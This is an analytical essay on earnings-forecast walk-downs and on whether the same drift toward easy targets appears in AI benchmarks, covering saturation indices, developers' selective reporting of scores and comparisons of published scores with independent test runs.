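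However forecasts come to be too low, an analyst who cared only about accuracy should eventually notice the errors and correct for them. Yet by January 1997 Microsoft had met or beaten forecasts in 41 of its 42 quarters as a listed company, according to a *Fortune* article that Bartov and colleagues quote. Bartov and colleagues leave open why analysts didn't raise their forecasts. In the shading model of the previous section, analysts leave the error uncorrected because they gain from it.

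There is some evidence of such a gain, the third sign. Teoh and colleagues found that analysts whose forecasts had followed a walk-down were more accurate in the next quarter or year, and they suggest that managers had rewarded cooperation with better access. Banking business may have mattered too. Ten large brokerages paid $1.4 billion to settle American regulators' allegations that investment banking had compromised their analysts' objectivity. The settlement is evidence that banking interests influenced analysts, but not that those interests lowered their quarterly forecasts.

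### Rival explanations

McVay, Nagar and Tang (2006), in *Trading incentives to meet the analyst forecast*, question the link between walk-downs and managers' share sales. They looked only at quarters from 1990 to 1999 in which earnings were close to the forecast. In 15,183 of these, the company matched the forecast or beat it by a cent, and in 6,769 it missed by one or two cents. Managers' net sales of shares, as a proportion of their holdings, were 56% higher after the company narrowly met or beat the forecast than after it narrowly missed.

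To detect guidance, the researchers estimated what each forecast should have been from the company's earnings a year before, their recent trend and the return on its shares. A forecast well below the estimate suggested that the company had talked it down. Such forecasts were more common when companies went on to narrowly meet or beat them, which fits the walk-down story. But the connection was no stronger when managers then sold a lot of shares.

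Managers' share sales were associated with unusually high accruals, which would point to one-sided gaming. The evidence is fairly weak, since a pattern at least this strong would arise by chance about 8% of the time if there were no real link. But share sales by outside directors and large shareholders, who can't easily change the accounts, showed no such pattern, which makes the evidence more convincing.

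The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The link between guidance and managers' sales reappeared when McVay and colleagues included all companies, not only those with results within two cents of the forecast. The narrower sample leaves out every case in which guidance left a comfortable margin, and guidance may have worked best in those cases. Companies may use guidance to bring the forecast within reach, then use accruals to gain the last cent. Neither study tests that sequence, and Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence often cannot separate the two methods.

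Another objection is that honest forecasts can be easy to beat. Durtschi and Easton (2005), whose argument McVay and colleagues discuss, point out that companies that miss tend to miss by a lot. Suppose the pump maker earns 102 cents in nine quarters out of ten and 82 cents in the tenth, when a large customer fails to pay. Its average is 100 cents, so an analyst who wants the smallest squared error will forecast 100. The company will beat this honest forecast 90% of the time. Honest forecasts should be too high about as often as too low only when good and bad surprises are similar in size.

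Lopsided surprises probably explain part of the high beat rate, but they explain the change in the 1990s less well. If they were the full explanation, the mean error would have stayed at zero, but Richardson and colleagues found a similar shift in mean errors. They had dropped errors larger than 10% of the share price, which averaged a miss of $1.20 a share, but their results held with a looser cutoff that removed only 0.2% of the sample. Large losses might also have become more common, but the share of unprofitable quarters in the sample stayed at 10% until 1994 and rose to 18% only in 1998–2001, after the shift had begun.

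Forecasting difficulty is a better explanation for the early optimism. The economic growth forecasters that Patatoukas and colleagues studied also started too high and came down, though they had no company to please. If slumps in profits are as hard to foresee as slumps in growth, company forecasts should decline in the same way. That would explain why, in the 1980s, forecasts approached the result from above. It does not explain why forecasts would fall below the result, or why they did so more often when insiders were about to sell.

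The consensus can also fall without any analyst cutting a forecast. The pump maker's median forecast fell by half a cent when its most optimistic analyst stopped covering the company. Neither Richardson and colleagues nor Bartov and colleagues required the first and last forecasts to come from the same analyst, so such departures could produce some of the walk-down. Richardson and colleagues checked whether a few analysts were responsible for the low final forecasts. Of the analysts who revised first in the last month of a quarter, 64.4% ended at or below the result, as did 63.8% of those who followed. Low final forecasts were therefore widespread, but a study would have to follow the same analysts from start to finish to show how many walked their forecasts down.

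### Companies that gain from a miss

Managers who want to buy shares have the opposite interest, because a low price helps them when they buy for themselves and helps the company when it buys back its own shares. Teoh and colleagues looked for the opposite pattern, a walk-up, in which forecasts start below the result and end above it. If the pump maker talked enthusiastically about new orders until the consensus rose from 98 to 102 cents, earnings of 100 cents would be a miss.

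Walk-ups were much rarer than walk-downs, occurring in 9% of quarters in 1984–94 and about 6% later. Shares in walk-up companies returned about 2.4 percentage points less over the quarter than shares in companies whose forecasts stayed low. Unlike the reward for a walk-down, this penalty lasted through 2006. Insiders bought more shares after walk-ups in all three periods that Teoh and colleagues examined, but the companies bought back significantly more shares only in 1984–94.

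It is unclear how many of these misses were deliberate. Insiders may buy because the price has dropped and they think the market has overreacted, just as they may sell after a lucky rise. The later cash flows of walk-up companies were no worse than those of companies whose forecasts stayed low, which suggests that the price did fall too far. Buying would then be attractive whether or not managers had planned the miss. The walk-up is still a useful check on the theory, which predicts that forecasts will become harder to meet when managers would gain more from a miss.

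### Do beaters do better afterwards?

Later performance is the closest thing in these records to the fifth sign, an independent yardstick, and the findings are mixed. Bartov and colleagues found that beating the last forecast predicted better later performance. Among companies whose results exceeded the first forecast by similar amounts, those that also beat the last one had sales growth of 23.0% the following year, against 16.5% for those that missed it. Their return on assets (profit as a share of everything the company owns) was 5.7%, against 2.9%. In the published version of the paper, they add that beats that look managed predict later performance almost as well as genuine ones.

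If that is right, investors have a good reason to pay more for shares in companies that beat forecasts. But companies that were already strong will beat forecasts more often and stay strong, so a high return on assets the next year doesn't necessarily mean that anything has improved.

Teoh and colleagues compared changes in performance at walk-down companies only with changes at companies whose forecasts stayed too high. In 1984–2000, return on assets improved more at the walk-down companies in the following quarter, but cash flow did not improve more in any period. Managers can influence cash flow, but generally less easily than reported profit, which they can adjust through accruals. So a beat after a walk-down seems to have overstated how well the company was doing, although a beat in general carried some real information.

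Company records for the 1990s fit the idea that companies and analysts drifted together toward easy targets better than they fit any single rival explanation. The case is weakest on the analysts' motives, which researchers mostly infer from circumstances, and on the earnings measure, which companies can partly control.

### After the rules changed

The United States changed its rules three times in under three years. Since October 23, 2000, Regulation Fair Disclosure has barred companies from giving important information to selected analysts or investors before the public. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 30, 2002 tightened the rules on company accounts after a series of accounting scandals. Regulation Analyst Certification, in force since April 14, 2003, requires analysts to certify that their reports reflect their own views and to disclose whether their pay depends on what they recommend.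 Richardson and colleagues noted in 2004 that none of the three requires a company to disclose, when it announces earnings, whether it or its insiders are about to sell shares.

In 2001–06 walk-downs fell to under 15% of quarters, and insiders no longer sold significantly more after them than after forecasts that had stayed too high, so the fourth sign had disappeared. As in 1991, the effect of the rules is hard to isolate, because they applied to everyone and came at the same time as a stock market crash and a wave of bad publicity about the earnings game. The reward for walk-downs had also faded in the second half of the 1990s, before any of the rules existed.

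Companies nevertheless kept beating forecasts. In Bartov and colleagues' sample, they met or beat the last forecast in 52% of quarters in 1983–93 and 69% in 1994–97. Figures from Teoh and colleagues' sample suggest a rate of about 70% in the mid-2000s. The recent S&P 500 figures are higher, at 84% in late 2026 and 78% on average, but they are not strictly comparable because they cover only very large companies and count only results above the forecast.

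Walk-downs within the quarter cannot have produced most of the beats in the 2000s, because by then beats from forecasts that were low throughout outnumbered beats that followed a walk-down by more than three to one. The companies may really have been improving faster than analysts expected, or the walk-down may have moved to an earlier date. Richardson and colleagues noted that over 70% of forecasts were too high at the start of a financial year but under 50% at the start of a quarter, and that companies seemed to be bringing forecasts down earlier and earlier. A forecast that fell from 106 to 98 cents before the quarter began would count as low throughout, as would one that stayed at 98 because analysts left out good news.

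The third quarter of 2026 is ambiguous in the same way. Estimates rose at first, yet more companies than usual beat them. Real improvement would produce that combination, and so would analysts raising their forecasts by less than the news justified. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know what analysts believed when they published their forecasts, which the forecasts alone do not show.

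## Surveys and experiments with analysts and managers

Managers say fairly openly that they keep public targets below what they expect to deliver. Analysts say that they depend on managers for access. This gives them a motive to publish easy forecasts, but it doesn't show that they act on that motive. An experiment published in 2008 seemed to show that they do, but the journal retracted the paper in 2015.

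Company records show forecasts, results and share sales, so researchers who use them have to infer what people wanted. With a survey, they can ask people directly. With an experiment, they can separate the effect of an analyst's relationship with a company from the effects of other differences between analysts. Analysts on good terms with a company may also know it better or work for larger brokerages, and either could change their forecasts. If researchers randomly assign some analysts a relationship to protect, those other differences should average out.

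### A retracted experiment

*Relationship Incentives and the Optimistic/Pessimistic Pattern in Analysts' Forecasts* (Libby, Hunton and colleagues, 2008) reported experiments with 81 experienced analysts from two brokerages. The analysts used historical information and management's guidance to forecast earnings either early or late in the quarter. Some had only an incentive to be accurate, while others also had a good relationship with management.

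According to the paper, forecasts were too high early in the quarter and too low late in it, and the swing was larger when analysts had a relationship to protect. In the debriefing, analysts reportedly said they knew about the pattern and believed it helped their future relationships with managers and clients. The benefits they mentioned most were favoured treatment on conference calls and access to information. If the data are sound, they would be strong evidence that relationships cause part of the walk-down and that analysts take part knowingly.

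Nobody can confirm that the data in the 2008 paper are sound, so the size of the reported effect can't be relied on. James Hunton, then an accounting professor at Bentley University, gathered the data. The university later concluded that he had committed scientific misconduct in two other articles, without his co-authors' knowledge. His three co-authors on the 2008 paper then asked the journal to retract it, according to the journal's *Retraction Statement* (2015). Hunton objected through his lawyer, who said that the data were valid but impossible to verify because the source firm no longer existed.

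Journals also retracted two related experiments by Hunton, Libby and Tan, as Retraction Watch's *Accounting professor notches 30 (!) retractions after misconduct finding* (2015) records. The 2002 experiment examined how analysts react to companies that release earnings news early, and the 2010 experiment examined when analysts correct for biased guidance. The results of the 2008 paper still circulate. LeCompte's *The Quarterly Earnings Forecast Walk-Down*, on an investment website, describes the paper's 47 analysts from one brokerage and 34 from the other without mentioning the retraction.

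Without Hunton's retracted experiment, the claim that relationships themselves change forecasts must rely on other evidence. The retraction doesn't show that the claim is false, and the evidence for the walk-down in market data never depended on Hunton's work.

Even an honest version of the experiment would have had weaknesses. An analyst forecasting an imaginary company has no real finance chief to offend. Analysts who read that they have a good relationship with management might also guess what the researchers expect and forecast accordingly.

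### What managers say

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed finance executives at 401 companies, mostly in late 2003, and interviewed 20 more. Among the listed companies, 73.5% of respondents called the analysts' consensus forecast an important benchmark for quarterly earnings, and 85.1% said the same of earnings in the same quarter a year before. At companies that many analysts follow, 82% called the consensus important, compared with 62% at companies with five analysts or fewer.

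The interviews suggest one reason investors might want both benchmarks. Executives pointed out that managers can guide analysts' forecasts but can hardly change last year's earnings once the company has filed them.

Executives cared about benchmarks mainly because of investors and their own careers. Of those surveyed, 86.3% said that meeting benchmarks builds credibility with the capital market, and 77.4% said that it helps the management team's reputation. Only 40.1% mentioned employee bonuses. Interviewees explained that bonuses often depend on a separate, harder internal target. At several companies, the analysts' consensus was below the budgeted earnings, and the budget was below a "stretch goal". The pump maker, for example, might have a consensus of 98 cents, a budget of 102 and a stretch goal of 106. Graham and colleagues add in a footnote that companies prefer external targets that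 are not a stretch.

This kind of gap is hard to see in company records because outsiders rarely know the internal target. But it came up in only a few interviews. For broader and more recent evidence, Call, Hribar and colleagues (2023), in *Corporate Managers’ Perspectives on Forward-Looking Guidance*, surveyed 357 managers, mostly investor relations officers, in June 2021. They asked managers whose companies publish earnings guidance, usually as a range, where in the range their private expectation lay. About 60% said above the midpoint and less than 7% said below. In addition, 24% said they would probably exceed even the top of the range.

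Suppose the pump maker publishes a range of 96 to 100 cents while its finance chief privately expects 99.5. An analyst who forecasts the midpoint, 98 cents, will be 1.5 cents too low, even though nobody has given a private hint or done a favour.

Managers said that one of the main benefits of guidance is managing analysts' expectations. Of those whose companies guide, 79% called it very important to meet their latest earnings guidance, compared with 62% for analysts' consensus forecast. One manager complained that "headlines get written about disappointing earnings by a penny or two".

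Low guidance can come from caution as well as from a wish for easy targets. A manager who fears a miss more than they value a beat will guide low even if analysts are completely honest. Managers' private expectations may also be poor predictions. Almost 90% of them were at least 70% confident that earnings would land within their first guidance range, but earnings at their companies had done so only 31% of the time.

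The survey still shows that many managers knowingly publish forecasts lower than what they expect. For managers and analysts to drift together toward easy targets, analysts must also leave that bias in place. The fact that companies so often beat analysts' forecasts suggests that analysts do, but managers' answers can't explain why.

Managers also described how they raise earnings to meet the target. Graham and colleagues asked executives what their companies might do if earnings looked likely to fall short near the end of a quarter. Of the executives, 79.9% said their companies might cut spending, for example on research, advertising or maintenance, and 55.3% said they would delay a new project even at a small loss of value. Only 27.9% would draw on reserves, and 7.9% would change accounting assumptions.

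These answers make it harder to find an independent yardstick, because a company that postpones maintenance raises its cash flow as well as its reported profit. The low figures for accounting methods may be less reliable. Graham and colleagues suggest that accounting scandals had stigmatized such adjustments, so executives may have been reluctant to use them or to admit to using them.

Managers' answers also depend on how the question is worded. In the 2021 survey, only 9% of managers at companies that issue guidance were very concerned that it would make managers put short-term targets ahead of long-term value, whereas 55.3% in the earlier survey said they would delay a project. The earlier question asked what specific actions they would take if they were about to miss a target, while the 2021 question asked how worried they were about their own company's judgement. Managers may readily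 admit that they would delay a project and still not regard it as a problem.

### What analysts say

Brown, Call and colleagues (2013), in *Inside the “Black Box” of Sell-Side Financial Analysts*, sent surveys to 3,341 analysts at brokerages and investment banks, received 365 replies and interviewed 18 of those who replied. Just over half of the respondents had direct contact with the chief executive or finance chief of a typical company at least five times a year. They rated private phone calls as the most useful form of contact for their forecasts, more than twelve years after Regulation Fair Disclosure. In a later survey of investor relations officers, Brown, Call and colleagues (2018) found that over 80% of companies hold private "call-backs" with analysts and large investors after their public earnings calls.

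The answers also show how analysts earn money from access to company managers. Investment funds vote on which brokerages have served them best, and direct their trading commissions accordingly. In the 2013 survey, 82.7% of analysts called these votes very important for their careers, and one interviewee said the votes determined a quarter of the bonus pool. Funds highly value meetings with company managers, so an analyst who can arrange them earns votes. Another interviewee explained that analysts lose revenue as well as information when a company cuts them off.

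Accurate forecasts, by contrast, were among the factors that mattered least for analysts' pay. A good relationship with management mattered significantly more than profitable stock recommendations, which mattered more than accurate forecasts. In terms of the shading model, these answers suggest that a company's goodwill is valuable and that the direct penalty for error is small, although analysts also want accurate forecasts as a basis for their recommendations. But the model also requires that a lower forecast earn the company's goodwill.

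The survey is ambiguous about whether low forecasts please managers. Analysts rated loss of access to management and greater credibility with clients as the two most likely consequences of issuing a forecast well below the consensus, though neither had an average rating significantly above the middle of the scale. Loss of access would suggest that low forecasts annoy managers. Timing may explain why a low forecast could do either. In January, when other analysts expect 106 cents, a forecast of 98 warns investors that the pump maker is in trouble, while the same forecast in late March gives the company an easy target. The survey question did not distinguish early forecasts from late ones, which Libby and colleagues' experiment was meant to do.

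Most of the interviewees' stories about punishment also concern recommendations to sell a share. After one analyst lowered a recommendation, the company immediately cancelled a series of planned investor meetings. This shows that companies can penalise analysts, but not that they do so for a forecast that is a few cents too high before an announcement.

The evidence about pressure is similarly weak. About 24% of analysts said that research managers at their own firms had at least occasionally pressed them to issue a lower earnings forecast than their research supported. Brown and colleagues consider this consistent with the walk-down, because fewer analysts, 15%, reported downward pressure on their stock recommendations. But 17% reported pressure to issue a higher forecast, and the difference from 24% was not statistically significant. Most of the analysts the researchers interviewed had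 never felt such pressure. The question also left out pressure from the companies that analysts cover.

One interviewed analyst described a subtler form of influence, in which managers choose which analysts to call first after an announcement and so "move the consensus to where they want it to be". The analyst was describing managers who try to raise low valuations because they want the share price to rise. Managers could presumably use the same method to bring down high forecasts, but the evidence is one person's account.

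Without the experiment's debriefing, there is less direct evidence that analysts know their forecasts are too low. The best remaining evidence may be Berger, Ham and Kaplan's finding that analysts' written comments predict errors in their own forecasts, which suggests that at least some analysts know more than their forecasts reflect. Analysts don't seem to find frequent beats suspicious, however. When asked which of 12 warning signs indicate that managers are deliberately misreporting, they ranked consistently meeting or beating targets second from last. In another survey that Brown and colleagues cite, finance chiefs gave that sign relatively strong support.

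### How far to trust the answers

About one in ten people contacted replied to each of the three main surveys. Graham and colleagues found no important differences between executives who answered early and those who answered late, which is weak evidence that those who never answered would have given similar answers. In the 2021 survey, respondents' companies were larger, had more analysts covering them and were more likely to give guidance than non-respondents' companies. The results may therefore describe large, closely watched companies better than small ones.

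Graham and colleagues also warn that stated beliefs may not match actions, and that executives may repeat explanations they learned in business school. Embarrassing answers deserve more trust than flattering ones, since few executives would falsely claim to sacrifice value to meet a quarterly earnings target. By the same reasoning, analysts deserve less trust when they rate professional integrity as an important determinant of their pay, which may be true but is also what they would like others to believe.

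### Linking answers to forecasts

Hutton (2005), in *Determinants of Managerial Earnings Guidance Prior to Regulation Fair Disclosure*, avoided some of these problems by using a survey about what companies did and then checking the forecasts. She used the survey, by the National Investor Relations Institute, to identify companies that had reviewed analysts' earnings models before the regulation took effect. In such a review, a company could go through the analyst's calculations and point out what looked wrong. Hutton assumed that companies that had done these reviews had guided the forecasts.

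Guided quarterly forecasts were more accurate than unguided ones, but also more often too low. The shading model can produce both results. Suppose a review reduces the analyst's uncertainty about the pump maker's earnings from a standard deviation of 3 cents to 2, and the analyst then shades the forecast down by one cent. The root-mean-square error falls from 3 cents to about 2.2, while the company's chance of a pass rises from 50% to 69%. An analyst who accepts a small bias in exchange for information can still be more accurate than before.

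Both groups of analysts cut their annual forecasts over the year, but the unguided analysts did so when most of the quarterly earnings news was bad, while the guided analysts did so even though most of it was good. Simple learning can't easily explain cuts after mostly good news, so this is some of the best evidence that contact with managers affects how forecasts fall. But companies chose whether to review the models, and those that did tended to have many analysts and complex businesses with hard-to-predict earnings. Forecasts for such companies might have been unusual even without the reviews.

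*The dark side of analyst coverage*, from the W. P. Carey School of Business, describes a study by Huang and colleagues of more than 52,000 quarterly results from 1996 to 2011. Companies with more analysts were more likely to match the forecast or beat it by a cent, and more likely to guide forecasts down. The researchers also studied companies that lost analysts because brokerages closed or merged, which probably had little to do with the companies' earnings. Those companies became less likely to meet forecasts. This supports a causal link between the number of analysts and companies' efforts to meet their forecasts. It doesn't isolate the effect of a good relationship, because a closure changes how many analysts follow a company, not how much the remaining ones want to please its managers.

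## Statistical studies of AI benchmarks

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* that nearly half of 60 well-known benchmarks could barely separate the five best AI models. Because most benchmarks keep the same questions, close scores at the top are not evidence that anyone has made a test easier, which limits the comparison with the high rates at which companies beat earnings forecasts. Developers can still keep succeeding by choosing which tests to publish results for.

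### How the saturation index works

To measure saturation, Akhtar and colleagues compared the score gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models on each benchmark with the variation that chance would produce.

Chance matters because a benchmark is only a sample of possible questions. A model that scores 90% on 900 questions might score 89% or 91% on another 900 of the same difficulty. For a score s on n questions, the standard error (the typical size of this variation) is

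SE(s) = √(s(1 − s)/n^α).

The exponent α, between 0 and 1, determines how many questions effectively count. With α = 1, every question counts in full, as in the usual formula. Akhtar and colleagues use α = 0.5, so 900 questions count as only 30. The standard error of the gap between the top score s₁ and the fifth score s₅ is

SE(gap) = √(SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)²),

and the normalised gap is

R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE(gap).

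The saturation index is exp(−R²). It equals 1 when the five models tie and falls toward 0 as the gap between them grows relative to chance. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation "low" from 0.01 to 0.3, "high" from 0.7, and "very high" from 0.9.

Suppose the best model scores 92% on a 900-question benchmark and the fifth-best scores 90%. With α = 0.5, the standard error of the gap is 7.4 percentage points, so R is 0.27 and the index is 0.93, which is very high. Raising α to 1 for the same scores reduces the standard error to 1.35 points, so R rises to 1.48 and the index falls to 0.11, which is low.

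Akhtar and colleagues chose α = 0.5 as a compromise. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with α = 1 the largest would appear to have almost no chance variation. They publish enough detail on five benchmarks to show how much the choice matters. LiveBench is a mixed test whose questions change regularly, MATH-500 contains competition mathematics, LiveCodeBench tests programming, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and Humanity's Last Exam consists of very difficult academic questions. The last column of the table gives the results of the same formula with α = 1.

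| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth model | Index with α = 0.5 | Index with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | Below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | Below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | Below 0.001 |

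All five benchmarks change category, but their order stays the same. The full sample of 60 benchmarks shows a similar pattern. When Akhtar and colleagues changed α from 0.5 to 1, the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. The index therefore ranks benchmarks by saturation reasonably well, but it is a poor guide to how many are saturated.

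A benchmark labeled "low" may still be unable to separate the top models. By the usual statistical standard, R must exceed 1.96 before a gap is unlikely to be due to chance, which corresponds to an index of only about 0.02. The gap between 92% and 90% in the example does not meet this standard with either value of α.

### What the sixty benchmarks showed

With α = 0.5, saturation was high or very high for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and very high for 14. The usual formula has a larger α, which lowers every index, so it would give a smaller count.

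The number of saturated benchmarks also depends on which models a researcher compares. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and removed the saturated ones before a different analysis. They counted a benchmark as saturated if the normalised gap between the best model and the median one was below 0.05. Only four benchmarks met this criterion. Most of their benchmarks were safety tests, so the samples are not strictly comparable. But the median of 53 models of all sizes is also much weaker than the fifth-best model in the world, so a test can separate it from the best model long after the top models' scores have become similar.

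Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation in 54.5% of benchmarks more than five years old, compared with 42.9% of those released within the previous two years. This difference is not statistically significant. If each group contained about 20 benchmarks, the gap of 12 percentage points would have a standard error of about 16. However, age had one of the most consistent effects in a regression that included other benchmark features, such as size, language and format.

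The other consistent effect was that larger tests were less saturated. This follows at least partly from the formula, because more questions mean a smaller standard error. If the two models in the example had scored 92% and 90% on 14,400 questions instead of 900, the index would have been about 0.75 instead of 0.93.

Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that hiding test questions prevents saturation, and they advise designers not to rely on it alone. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to show that hiding questions doesn't help. If hiding them cut the saturation rate from 50% to 25%, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that at least two of the four private benchmarks were saturated, and the study would then have found no difference.

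Saturation is also an odd way to judge hidden tests, whose main purpose is to stop developers from training on the answers. A hidden test will also saturate if models really learn the subject. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, cites a case in which GPT-4 solved all ten older programming problems from a competition website and none of ten recent ones, which suggests that it had memorised the older ones. Hidden questions guard against this, but imperfectly, because a tester has to send them to the developer's servers to run a commercial model, and the developer could keep them.

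Akhtar and colleagues suspect that benchmarks saturate because developers gradually optimise their models for fixed tests, but they say their analysis does not identify the mechanism. Their data would look much the same if models had simply become better at the tasks.

### Crowded scores and easier tests

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark stagnant rather than saturated when the best models have similar scores well below the ceiling (the highest score anyone could expect). The models may share a weakness, or the questions may be too noisy to reveal differences between the models. A new kind of model could still score well above the rest, which would make the benchmark useful again.

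LiveBench is an example of stagnation. Its top scores were around 79%, while the top five on MATH-500 were all between 98.2% and 99.2%, yet LiveBench has the higher index. The formula does not distinguish stagnation from saturation because Akhtar and colleagues estimate the ceiling as the best score so far, which the leading model has reached by definition. Some of the 29 benchmarks may therefore be stagnant, with plenty of room for higher scores.

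Neither condition means that the test has become easier. A test becomes easier only if someone changes the questions, the scoring or the pass mark in the models' favour.

A model of benchmark scores by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, shows how saturation can arise from improvement alone. They give each AI model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and assume that

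score = σ(a(C − D)),

where a determines how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and estimated that the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and a steepness of 3, and two leading models with capabilities of 2.0 and 2.2 score 50% and 65% on it. After two years of progress at the estimated rate, their successors have capabilities of 3.1 and 3.3 and score 96% and 98%. The capability gap is still 0.2, but the score gap has shrunk from 15 points to less than 2. The benchmark has saturated even though nobody gamed it and its difficulty never changed.

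### Choosing which scores to show

Developers usually announce a new model with a table or chart of benchmark results. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, examined the announcements for 139 models that 11 major developers released in 2025, and found that they highlighted 231 benchmarks. Of these, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. The most frequently highlighted benchmark, AIME 2025, which is based on a mathematics competition, appeared in only 46.8% of the announcements.

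This much variety gives developers room to select flattering results. Suppose a developer tests a new model on 20 benchmarks, and the model is exactly as good as a rival's overall. On each benchmark, the difference between their scores varies independently around zero with a standard deviation of 2 points, partly by chance and partly because each model has its own strengths. If the developer publishes only the five results that compare best with the rival's, its model will seem to lead by 2.4 points on average, and more than 99% of the time it will be ahead on all five. The developer can pick a different five for the next release and will almost always appear to be ahead, although the tests haven't changed and its models are no better than the rival's.

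Real models have different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than their overall capability would predict on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Either company could make an honest case for its models by emphasising the benchmark that suits them.

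The more benchmarks disagree, the more easily a developer can find a favourable result by choosing among them. Desai and colleagues found that tests of knowledge and tests of reasoning ranked models in much the same order. Safety tests often disagreed, even when they were meant to measure the same thing. For some pairs of tests for bias, or for refusing harmful requests, the correlation between rankings was near or below zero.

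Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, is often the only bias result that developers report for commercial models. One BBQ question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that rankings by BBQ accuracy matched rankings on reasoning tests more closely than rankings on other bias tests. A developer that reports only this score may therefore appear to reduce bias with each release when its models are mainly getting better at reasoning.

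Developers can also choose how to describe a result. The LiveCodeBench paper describes the benchmark as a programming test, but only 53.7% of the announcements that Baack and colleagues examined described it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, and xAI once used it to illustrate "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmarks in announcements serve marketing at least as much as measurement. Their figures show that developers have wide freedom to choose which benchmarks they report. The figures cannot show how often developers use that freedom to hide weak results, because outsiders cannot see the scores a developer leaves out. Some of the variety has innocent explanations. The sample includes models that generate images, audio and video, which need different tests from a chatbot. Also, 28.1% of the benchmarks were first released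 in 2025, so some had little time to appear in a second announcement. The study covers only one year and excludes model cards, the longer technical documents where developers may report more results.

### Are the published scores accurate?

A developer can select its results and still report each of them accurately. The research organisation Epoch AI compared published scores on GPQA-Diamond with its own test runs for eight leading models, each from a different developer. The published score was higher for six models and lower for two, but no gap was larger than 2.8 points, and none was statistically significant. For GPT-5, OpenAI had reported 85.7% and Epoch AI measured 84.5%.

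This is good evidence against large exaggerations, but not against small ones. With standard errors of 2 to 3 points, a published score would have to be roughly 4 to 6 points too high for the difference to be statistically significant. Averaging over the eight models gives a more sensitive test. The published scores were 0.7 points higher on average, with a standard error of about 1 point, so an average exaggeration of up to about 2.5 points remains possible.

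The close match is somewhat surprising because testers run even this simple benchmark in different ways. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* lists differences in the wording of the instructions and in temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. A developer could also ask a model each question many times and report its most common answer, which can raise the score, but Epoch AI found no evidence of developers doing this.

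The comparison can only cover available scores. Mistral had not reported a GPQA result for its model, so Epoch AI used one from a third party that the company had endorsed. That score, 48.6%, was the lowest of the eight published scores. This is consistent with selective reporting, though a single case is weak evidence.

Epoch AI's figures also suggest that the usual formula, with α = 1 in the saturation index, is more realistic for GPQA-Diamond than α = 0.5. With α = 0.5, a score of 85% would have a standard error of at least 7 points, about three times Epoch AI's estimates for scores near that level. Differences in instructions and settings add some variation, but evidently not much, since the two sets of scores were so close. If α = 1 is also more realistic for other benchmarks, Akhtar and colleagues' count of 29 saturated benchmarks is too high.

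### Why developers drop old tests

A developer has a good reason to stop reporting a test on which every leading model scores 98%. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), several leading models now score above 90% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Reports on GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 give no score for MMLU or MATH-500, and developers of leading models now favour harder tests such as GPQA-Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. But according to the paper, a developer may also omit a test to save money or to improve its competitive position, so a missing score does not prove that the test was saturated.

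The choice of replacement is better evidence of whether developers are steering toward easy targets, because if they were, the new tests should be easier than the old ones. Ho and colleagues found that the estimated difficulty of benchmarks has risen over time, which is the opposite of a walk-down. If the developers in the earlier example replaced their saturated benchmark with one that has a difficulty of 4 and the same steepness, the best model's score would fall from 98% to 11%.

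Like the managers' targets in Matejka and colleagues' surveys, a benchmark can get harder and still become easier to pass if capability grows faster than difficulty. It is hard to say whether capability or difficulty has grown faster. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had done well on them.

### Applying the five signs

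Saturation alone does not show the first of the five signs of joint drift, because the target has not moved. When developers replace a saturated test, the target does move, but it usually becomes harder for current models to reach.

Selective reporting fits the first two signs better. The tests by which the public judges a model change from one announcement to the next, and the developer knows the scores before deciding which to publish. The pump maker would have the same advantage if it could wait until the quarter was over and then choose whether to compare its earnings with the January forecast, the March forecast or last year's result. But selective reporting is closer to one-sided gaming than to joint drift, because the developer chooses alone and the people who wrote the tests need not change anything.

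The third sign, a gain for the evaluator, is clearest when a developer writes its own test. Baack and colleagues found 36 benchmarks that a developer had wholly or partly created and then used on one of its own models. OpenAI highlighted ten that it had created. Just over half of the 36 dated from 2025, which suggests that the practice is growing, although announcements tend to feature recent tests. In these cases one company is both evaluator and evaluated party, so it could set itself an easy target without any help. But it may have written the test because nobody else had one for a new ability.

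Outside evaluators can gain too. Truong and colleagues warn that a company that runs a private benchmark may also sell access to it or offer consulting to developers, and could shape the test to favour its clients. They recommend keeping the questions secret while publishing what the test is meant to measure and how its designers checked that it does. They do not measure how often these business ties lead to easier tests.

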